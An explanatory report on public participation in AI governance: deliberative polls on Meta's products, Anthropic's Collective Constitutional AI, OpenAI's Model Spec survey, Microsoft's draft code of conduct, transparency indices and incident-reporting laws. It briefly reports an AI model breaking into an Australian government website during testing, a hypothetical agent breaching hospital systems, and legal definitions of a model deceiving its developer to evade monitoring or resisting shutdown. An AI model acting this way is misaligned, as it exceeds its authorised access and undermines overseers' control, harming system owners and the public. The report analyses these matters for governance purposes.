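Slanted materials would tend to move opinion in the sponsor's favour, and some of the results fit that pattern. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives figures for ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. In all ten, more people said after deliberating than before that AI had a positive impact on their lives, with increases ranging from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. But participants may simply have learned about uses they found helpful. In the wearables forum, they also turned sharply against glasses that record unprompted,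 a shift that a sponsor slanting the briefing would have had little reason to encourage.

### Small groups and expert panels

The lab's participants talk by video in small groups moderated by software. The platform manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group on to the next proposal. A human moderator can notice that someone is upset or confused, but may also steer the discussion, and different moderators will steer it differently. A separate Stanford team built the platform with the lab, so Meta does not supply it.

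If the moderation is poor, a few people will do most of the talking, or participants will feel pushed towards a conclusion. At the wearables forum, over 90% agreed that the platform had given everyone a chance to take part, but 20% (about 64 of the 319 people) agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have meant only that it kept asking for opposing arguments. Outside researchers could help to settle this if they could read the transcripts.

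Near the end of each discussion, the groups agree on questions for a panel of experts. The organisers decide who sits on the panel, and the lab looks for experts who disagree with each other. In the 2023 and wearables forums, many of the experts came from the advisory committee that had vetted the briefing materials. The panel could therefore overlook the same considerations that the committee had missed in the materials. Outside experts also cannot answer questions about figures a company does not disclose, such as how often its staff look at users' recordings.

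### The second survey

The second survey repeats the first. Organisers usually run it right after the event, when participants remember the arguments best, but a further survey some months later would show whether their new opinions last. The table below gives some of the wearables results.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
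| Glasses should always process their surroundings and decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| The wearer should control processing and recording | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| There should be no rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
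| Governments should decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% |

Opposition to glasses that record on their own rose 18 points, the largest change. Support had been low from the start and hardly fell, so most new opponents had probably been undecided or given no opinion.

Support for government control rose by 7.3 points, while the share of people who didn't know or didn't answer fell by 7.4 points. The average rating among people with an opinion barely moved, and the difference was not statistically significant. Discussion seems to have helped people form a view without making the group as a whole much keener on government control.

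Participants also took a short knowledge test before and after the deliberation. The share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who could define a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact, rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% correctly identified the kind of data that language models use, up from 12%, and 47% knew how AI models learn, up from 40%. The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works. That limitation matters less for a question about recording in public than it would for one about a model's technical risks.

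### The control group

Opinions can change between two surveys for reasons that have nothing to do with the event, such as a scandal in the news. The first survey may also have made people think about the subject. Organisers can allow for this by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change, a method called difference in differences:

effect of the event = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

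Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose by 17.7 points among participants at the wearables forum. The lab surveyed the control group before and after the event, but its report compares the two groups only beforehand, so a reader can't tell how much of the rise to credit to the deliberation. If support had also risen by 5 points in the control group, for example, the estimated effect of taking part would be only 12.7 points. Chang and colleagues' report on the 2023 forum does better, with a section comparing the changes in both groups.

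Comparing the groups before the event is still a useful check on whether they were alike. At the wearables forum, the groups were similar in age, gender, education and the share living in cities, and their ratings differed significantly on only two proposals. With at least 27 proposals, chance alone would typically produce one or two such differences.

A control group has its own weaknesses. In 2023 more than 60% of the people invited to the forum did not take part, and those who did may have been more open to persuasion. Almost 39% of the American control group did not complete the second survey. A careful organiser would check whether the people who dropped out had answered the first survey differently from those who remained.

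### Publication

Finally, the organisers have to decide what to publish, how soon, and who writes it. Stanford reports the results of these forums, which makes it harder for a sponsor to hide an unfavourable finding. The wearables report shows, for example, that 63% of participants opposed letting companies decide how people use AI glasses in public.

Full tables also let readers correct mistakes. The wearables report describes a 9.7-point fall between 2023 and 2025 in the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, but its own figures, 54.4% and 47.2%, give a fall of 7.2 points. The two forums had different participants and subjects, so even the correct figure is only a rough guide to how American opinion has changed.

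Omissions are harder to spot. Participants in the same forum discussed sharing their data with AI companies in return for better products, a topic of obvious interest to Meta. The report has no table comparing their opinions on this before and after deliberation, and two of the questions appear only in a comparison of urban, suburban and rural participants. There may be an innocent reason, such as plans for a separate report. An organiser could remove the doubt by publishing the full questionnaire before the event and reporting the answers to every question afterwards.

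Delay also makes the results less useful. The reports on the chatbot and wearables forums came out about six and seven months after the events, and an AI company can change its products a good deal in that time.

### Findings on chatbots and agents

In the 2023 chatbot forum, the statement that chatbots replicate biases in the data they learn from gained more agreement across the four countries than any other general statement about AI. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, but by only 2.9 in Brazil and 3.9 in Germany. Participants also became more favourable towards chatbots in some respects. In Spain, the share who agreed that people will feel less lonely with chatbots rose by 10.6 points, to a majority.

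People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious than those who had, and were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. Chang and colleagues found that discussion generally moved each group towards the other. Taking part also seems to have led more people to try chatbots. The share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the surveys.

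The Industry-Wide Forum asked participants how people should use AI agents and where they saw the most value in them. According to Meta, participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, as long as the agent asks about it instead of guessing from the person's location or language. Neither Meta's summary nor the lab's announcement gives the size of any shift in opinion, a gain in knowledge or a comparison with a control group. Both leave those details to a longer results report.

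### A deliberation about legislation

The agenda for the October 2025 deliberation came from the Colorado AI Act, which the state legislature passed in 2024 to protect consumers from discrimination and other harms when algorithms help make decisions about them. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use these systems.

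No AI company chose these questions, which included what the law should require of companies, a subject a company might prefer to avoid. Legislators can also turn an answer into a binding rule. But the Act deals with systems that make predictions about people, such as whether a tenant will pay rent, and not with generative AI, so it has little to do with most of a frontier developer's decisions. The Colorado sample of 52 was also too small to estimate the state's opinion precisely.

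The law was already in dispute. Government Technology reports that Colorado moved the start of enforcement from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and that a state working group then approved a framework for changing the rules. No known change to the law resulted from the deliberation.

### Whether the companies changed anything

A well-run deliberative poll can provide good evidence of people's considered opinion, but it can't show whether the result influenced the company's decision. The company might have made the same decision without asking anyone, and there is no control group to compare it with.

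No change to a Meta product or policy is known to have followed the 2023 chatbot forum. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, helped write the report on it. Almost two years later, in *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) said that news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines were a reminder of how often a small group makes the rules for AI in private. Her article suggests that the forum had not made Meta's rule-writing more open, though she does not say that Meta ignored the forum.

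The results of the Industry-Wide Forum are similar in this respect. In its summary, updated in March 2026, Meta calls public consultation an important step but names no decision that changed because of it. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said participants' views underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which she said the company already focused on. In December 2025, representatives of Meta and Cohere attended a symposium in Washington with two members of Congress and discussed how companies could bring public feedback into AI development. The Hoover Institution, which hosted the event, reports no commitment from either company.

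Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* announced an invitation-only symposium for July 2026 as part of an effort to produce guidelines on building AI agents. That forum could have a real effect through the guidelines if companies adopted them and explained which parts came from the public, but the announcement names no company that had agreed to do so.

The wearables report says only that the forum gives companies an "opportunity" to keep AI focused on people. If Meta's next glasses recorded only when the wearer told them to, that would match what participants wanted, but Meta might have planned it before the forum.

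The forums may have had some influence even though no changes were documented. Groves and colleagues were told that a company might treat the details of its participation work as commercially sensitive, so a useful result could change a product without anyone outside the company hearing about it. A company that wanted credit for listening could say before a forum which decisions were still open and what it currently planned to do. Afterwards it could publish a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any it rejected. People could then see whether the company had changed its plans, though it would still be free to reject every recommendation.

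### Participation for show

Critics call an exercise "participation washing" when it makes an organisation look responsible but gives participants little or nothing. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees brought up the term. A practitioner at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. They also worried about "responsible AI" becoming a marketing veneer, and described colleagues who took comfort in having talked to "some Black people" who said a product was fine.

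These are serious charges, though the most striking ones come from one person, and the interviews predate these forums. Many of the interviewees were already interested in participation or ethics, which may have made them more alert to its failures. Their accounts show that a company can pressure its own staff to get a convenient answer, but not that Meta pressured Stanford this way.

The organisers reply to this criticism that the company does not run the discussion. Outsiders vet the briefing materials, software moderates the groups, experts with different views answer questions, and Stanford publishes the findings. Before the event, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* to make the results public. These arrangements would make it difficult for a sponsor to get a different result from the researchers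 by asking for one.

A company can accept every result of a fair discussion and give up very little if it has kept the decisions it cares about most off the agenda. The remit of a deliberation therefore matters, and Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examine it alongside the purpose and outcomes of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Participants in Meta's forums could write their own questions for the experts, but they gave their verdicts on proposals that the organisers had prepared.

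The lab's own plans show how a sponsor's concerns can shape an agenda without anyone interfering in the discussion. Its July 2026 symposium was about what drives people to adopt AI and what obstacles they face. That framing makes a considered decision not to use AI look like an obstacle to overcome. Putting an independent committee in charge of the remit would help, as would letting participants add their own proposals.

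Siu accepts that voluntary experiments are not enough and wants policymakers to create frameworks that encourage companies to use deliberation. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees suggested the US Food and Drug Administration's process for medical devices as a model, which they said requires companies to involve patients. Another interviewee, who worked at a large AI company, expected firms to look for a way around any such rule.

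## Turning public input into rules for a model

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a public consultation changed a company's product. They can more easily tell whether it changed the company's model rules, the published document describing how its models should behave, because they can compare the text before and after the consultation. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, and OpenAI calls it the Model Spec. But an opinion still has to pass through six stages before it affects what a model does, and it can be lost at any of them.

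| Stage | What the developer does | How an opinion can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Asks people for statements, votes or rankings | Nobody asks about the subject |
| Combine | Works out what the group wants | An average hides a minority |
| Write | Turns the result into a general rule | The rule covers more or less than people meant |
| Approve | Decides whether to adopt the rule | Staff reject the rule or weaken it |
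| Train | Uses the rule to change the model | The model learns something else |
| Test | Checks how the model behaves | The test measures something other than the rule |

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project took public opinion through most of these stages. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* what they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

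The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which the recruitment firm could not track. They screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. According to the paper, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the population, including people AI could affect even if they never use it.

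Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They did not discuss the statements, as the members of a deliberative poll would have. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants then added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is the number of votes per statement submitted.)

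Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was a good reason to keep it out of the training principles, but the participant had also raised the question of what a company should do when a user describes a crime. The process had no way to pass that question to anyone who could answer it.

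To combine the votes, the organisers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. The score for a statement *s* is the estimated chance that a random member of group A agrees with it, multiplied by the same chance for group B:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the public constitution. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with it, it would score 0.72 and narrowly miss. If 98% of the larger group but only half of the smaller one agreed, it would score 0.49, even though about 81% of all participants supported it. (This uses the reported group sizes of 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants.)

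The score therefore stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it protects only groups identified from voting patterns. Blind users, for example, might be spread across both groups, and their votes would then get no extra weight on a question about screen readers.

The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number of ideas. This made the two documents easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. It also meant that the number of ideas in the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

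Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which turns a requirement into a comparison. If a model produces two rude answers, the principle still favours the less rude one.

### The two trained models

Huang and colleagues found roughly 50% overlap in concepts between the public constitution and Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The 50% figure is approximate because the researchers matched ideas by hand and some matches were borderline. For example, they counted a public principle against sexual harassment as overlapping with a general one against harassing responses. The two texts were also not fully independent, since a third of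 the starting statements for the public version drew on Anthropic's constitution.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Everything else was the same for both models, including the other training data and the number of training steps.

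| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

An Elo score summarises how often raters prefer one model to another. A gap of 22 points means raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, and they describe the models as equivalent in their abstract. They label the last row of their table "harmfulness" but treat it as harmlessness in the text. If the text is correct, the model trained on the company's rules did slightly better.

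The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American political opinion, across the spectrum from very liberal to very conservative. The rules, which came from the American public, asked for impartiality, and the researchers think the model declined to give political opinions more often as a result. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from how they would behave themselves.

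When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why the evidence shows it was real, while the other model refused to answer. This fits the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity. But two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, notes that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The experiment also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A friendly answer to someone who believes the moon landing was faked may not be the most objective one, and participants never voted on whether friendliness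 or objectivity should come first.

The experiment can't show whether Anthropic's current constitution is based on any public process. Anthropic could make that clear by marking any passages that came from the public and explaining how they got there.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey that asked people about particular answers instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Roughly a third lived in the United States, so the other countries averaged about 37 participants each. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English.

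Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Each prompt came with four answers. OpenAI generated three to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of its models at the time. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote some of their own.

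Concrete answers have an advantage over statements like "AI should be respectful", which nearly everyone can support while disagreeing about what counts as respect. But participants could only choose between the answers they were shown, and the survey provided little information about subjects that OpenAI's prompts left out.

OpenAI then used a reasoning model, in a system it called the Model Spec Ranker, to rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. When the system ran on GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

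### What the 80% measures

The 80% figure measures agreement between participants' rankings and a model's reading of the Spec. It doesn't measure approval of the Spec, which OpenAI did not ask participants to read. A participant could rank the answers exactly as the model did and still object to a rule that never came up, or to OpenAI writing the rules at all.

OpenAI's reference to "pairwise preferences" suggests that it counted agreement pair by pair. Four answers make six pairs, so 80% would then mean that a participant and the ranker ordered about five of the six pairs the same way. Random ranking would score 50% on this measure, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds, though still well above chance.

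Some of the agreement may have nothing to do with the Spec. OpenAI says that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the rules. A model that has learned what people tend to like could agree with them fairly often without any rules. Researchers could test this by having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence that people like what the Spec requires.

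The average could also hide a group with very different views. If 90% of participants agreed with the ranker 85% of the time, and the other 10% agreed only 35% of the time, the overall figure would be 80%. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants can reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, but it focused on preferences participants shared.

The ranker also had to interpret ambiguous rules. OpenAI's example is that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could lead to different rankings depending on what "generally" allows. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who may have to choose between several outcomes that existing rules and precedents support in a new case. A different ranker might therefore have produced a different level of agreement from the same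 survey and Spec.

### Which proposals OpenAI accepted

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. But a researcher could not read every response if there were many more participants.

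Both methods require inferring a general rule from a single conversation. Suppose a participant prefers the gentlest of four replies to a grieving user. They may want gentler replies for everyone who is grieving, for everyone who is upset, or only for someone in that exact situation. OpenAI says that to be certain, it would have to go back to people and ask them about the proposed change. It did not do this with its final proposals, so its interpretation "may not perfectly match their intent".

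OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec was already meant to express but expressed unclearly, from changes of principle, where they wanted something the Spec did not support. Clarifications are easier for the company to accept because it only has to admit that its wording was poor.

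Practical problems in two areas kept OpenAI from adopting some of the changes. More generally, the reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and a model's ability to reliably tell what a user intended. They also considered whether permissive rules could allow mass manipulation, which suggests that some proposals would have loosened the Spec.

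Participants would have had trouble judging that last risk because the survey showed them individual conversations. A persuasive message about an election may look harmless in one conversation but become dangerous when someone orders a million versions, each aimed at a different voter. The survey also did not ask participants to weigh one principle against another, so they could say, for example, whether they liked an answer containing erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

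OpenAI therefore had good reasons not to adopt every popular proposal. But its reviewers also considered product plans, so people can't tell whether safety or convenience decided a refusal unless OpenAI gives a specific reason for each one. OpenAI did publish the dataset of public input, so other researchers can look for disagreements that its own analysis missed.

OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change a rule in the Model Spec the higher that rule ranks. Hard rules, which users can't override, rank above defaults, which they often can. Hard rules mainly cover serious dangers, such as help with building a bomb. People who never use ChatGPT may care most about these rules, because the rules protect them from other people's use of it. The survey gave participants a better chance of changing defaults, many of which a user could already change by asking.

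### From the Model Spec to a model

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that a group drawn from several departments gives final approval. The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback since the first version in 2024. But members of the public can only suggest changes, while a citizens' council with the power to choose the rules could approve them.

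A new rule may take time to affect a model. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a model may not yet have been trained to follow the current text. Training can also teach a model something that conflicts with the Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answer during training for the wrong reason, then behave differently in a new situation. For instance, a model could learn to add a balanced summary to any prompt containing the word "election", but give a one-sided answer about a referendum.

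In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The tests can show whether a model broadly behaves as intended. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply better than its older ones, though a small part of the improvement comes from testing older models against rules written after their release. A few examples per rule may miss the unusual cases that led people to ask for a change. A developer that adopts a public proposal could add the conversations behind it to the test, provided it keeps them out of the training data.

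### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft AI invited public comment on its rules before using them in training, when they are easier to change. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models and opened it to comment for six weeks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft planned to revise the draft later in the year and use the new version to guide models from 2027. Microsoft had already consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public.

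The draft takes firm positions on several disputed questions. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, it bars models from resisting correction or shutdown, requires them to fail a task rather than break a rule, and states that they are not conscious. People could object to any of these positions during the consultation.

Some of Microsoft's questions were better suited to specialists. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes the company asking where its language was "too loose to evaluate" and how to make "human flourishing" more concrete. Microsoft also asked how to keep accelerating progress while maintaining safety constraints, which takes the acceleration for granted. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters he wanted views on how AI should interact with someone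 in a sensitive state, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Members of the public could more easily answer that question from their own experience.

Microsoft also published its first testing plans, so people could comment on how it would test whether models follow the rules as well as on the rules themselves. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, says the tests cover 15 behaviours, which Microsoft breaks down into smaller features that it can score. In one scenario, a model must stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the parts it has already finished. Microsoft generated the example conversations with one of its own models, so they may leave out situations that real users get into. Microsoft acknowledges that the behaviours can conflict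 and that nobody has settled how to measure human wellbeing.

The six weeks of public comment ended in late October. Microsoft had promised to publish what it learned and a revised code by the end of the year. By mid-November it did not appear to have published either yet. On 17 November it announced new models for coding and cybersecurity (The Korea Times, *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity*, 2026). The public's comments probably had no effect on these models, because the revised code is meant to guide models only from 2027.

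### A response record

People who comment on model rules should be able to find out what happened to their suggestions. A developer could publish a record that lists, for each major proposal, what people said, what it decided, who made the decision and why, and how it tested the resulting behaviour.

The example below starts from the real disagreement over political content in OpenAI's survey. The last column is invented to show what a complete entry might contain.

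| Part of the record | From OpenAI's accounts | Invented details |
|---|---|---|
| What people said | Participants' rankings differed from the ranker's on some political content | Most of those who saw the relevant prompts wanted the model to write campaign messages for a chosen group of voters |
| Decision | OpenAI adopted some of the survey's proposals, deferred some and set others aside | Refused, with another review in six months |
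| Who decided | Staff from several departments approve changes to the Spec | A named head of model policy, after one reviewer had argued for a trial |
| Reason | Individual conversations do not reveal the risk of targeted political persuasion on a large scale | The model cannot tell whether a request is one of thousands from the same campaign |
| Test | Scenarios check the model's behaviour against the Spec | 200 pairs of requests, one for a speech to the general public and one for a message aimed at a particular group |

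Testing matters even though the company refused the proposal. In this example, the model should write the general speech and decline the targeted message. If it declined both, it would be stricter than the rule requires, and participants who had asked for more help with political writing could fairly complain. The company could publish the test results for each new model, because later training might change the behaviour even if the rule stayed the same.

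*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for important decisions at AI developers, such as whether to release a model. It would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. A named person would own each decision, so that responsibility isn't spread across a committee. But only an outside supervisor would see the names of staff who had objected, so that junior employees could speak up safely.

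They also warn that a company might hear objections properly but write them down only after it has decided. The record would then show that someone disagreed, but not that the disagreement could have changed the decision. A developer writing rules for a model could avoid this by publishing its draft reply to each proposal and giving participants a few weeks to respond before it makes a final decision. It could also report how many of its draft decisions changed as a result, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than how often somebody stopped a decision altogether.

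Such a record would still provide only answerability if nobody could act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a serious failure to trigger a public review that could lead to a correction or, where justified, a sanction. The review would judge how the developer made its decision rather than the outcome. A developer could defend itself if it had given a sensible written reason for refusing a proposal, even if the refusal later proved to be a mistake. It would not have this defense if it had left a warning unanswered.

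## Telling the public what was built and what went wrong

People can't judge a developer's conduct unless they know what it did. Some of this information comes from documents that developers choose to publish, and some from reports that new laws require. Much of what the laws require goes only to government offices. None of the three main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to notify the people affected by an incident.

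### What an affected person needs to know

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital manager would want to ask the agent's developer what the agent can do and how it was tested. If the developer had foreseen a break-in and carried on anyway, she would want to know why, and who made that decision. She might also ask whether the same thing had happened elsewhere, and where to complain. Some of the answers are in existing documents.

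| Question | Document that may answer it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What can the system do? | System card | Models that never leave the company |
| What did the developer test? | System card | Full results, and tests for less extreme harms |
| Which risks did it accept? | Safety framework and system card | The reasons for accepting a particular risk |
| Who decided? | Safety framework | The name of a responsible person |
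| What has gone wrong? | Incident report | Reports that only an authority receives |
| Where can people complain? | Transparency report, which some laws require when a model comes out | Any promise of a reply |

A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework describes OpenAI's general approach to risk, including assessments that draw on sources such as model tests, market analyses, outside experts and investigations of serious incidents. About three weeks later, one of OpenAI's models broke into an Australian government website during internal training and testing. The site's owners could not have learned from the framework why OpenAI had considered that exercise safe enough to run.

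A system card would probably not have helped either, because developers normally publish one when they release a model. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that this model was experimental, that it had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and that the company did not intend to release it. People outside a company can be exposed to a model that has no public documentation.

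### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A Stanford-led team has tried to measure how much developers disclose. Its Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could publish about how it built a model, what the model can do, or how people use it. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after their models were released. The last omission matters most to affected communities, since a translator or a school would want to know about a model's effects more than its architecture.

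The fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition added questions on subjects such as how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Harder questions or the addition of less open companies can lower the average even if no company became more secretive. Comparing the same companies on unchanged questions would show the trend better.

A high score also doesn't show that a company's statements are true. The scorers look at whether a company has disclosed something, but they can't inspect its systems to check that the disclosure is accurate. A company could earn a point for incident reporting with a clear list that left out most of its incidents, as California alleges OpenAI's public disclosures did. The index is therefore better at detecting missing disclosures than false ones. Detecting false ones requires auditors or evaluators with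 access to the company's records.

### Three sets of legal duties

New York State's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing and following a safety framework.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, giving basic facts such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single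 incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Large developers must separately send a new state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months unless they agree another schedule. The office must restrict access to these summaries, and the public can't obtain them or the incident reports through a public-records request. From 2028 the office will give the governor and legislative leaders an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

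California's *SB 53* works in much the same way. It has a confidential channel for summaries of internal risks and exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. A developer can put its transparency report in a system card (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The state may share an incident report with the legislature, the governor or the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

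The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Companies whose models pose the most serious risks must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it give the AI Office full reports on their models' risks and publish shorter versions if doing so would help assess or reduce those risks.

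| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Safety framework and transparency report | Safety framework and transparency report | Summary of training data, and some summaries about risk |
| What only authorities see | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports and full risk reports |
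| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Varies with the harm, such as 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | When the developer becomes aware |
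| Duty to tell affected people | None | None | None |

The California deadlines come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that New York chose a much shorter deadline, though it otherwise moved its law closer to California's. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the EU deadline and another of 15 days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It adds that these reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

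Even the 24-hour duty doesn't guarantee that the people in danger will hear from the developer. In New York, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, and those people may have to rely on that authority to warn them. Data-protection laws often require companies to notify people whose personal information has leaked, and the RAISE Act leaves those duties in place. But those laws don't require companies to notify someone whose systems an agent has entered without touching personal data.

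### What counts as an incident

A reporting deadline is no use if an event falls outside the definition of an incident. The RAISE Act covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
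- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Act's emergency reporting system leaves out most of the harms that affected communities complain about. A developer doesn't have to report that its model unfairly rejects job applicants, or that a data centre has pushed up its neighbours' electricity bills. This is reasonable for an emergency system, because a 72-hour deadline would make little sense for a harm that builds up over years. But no other part of the Act requires developers to publish information about these harms either.

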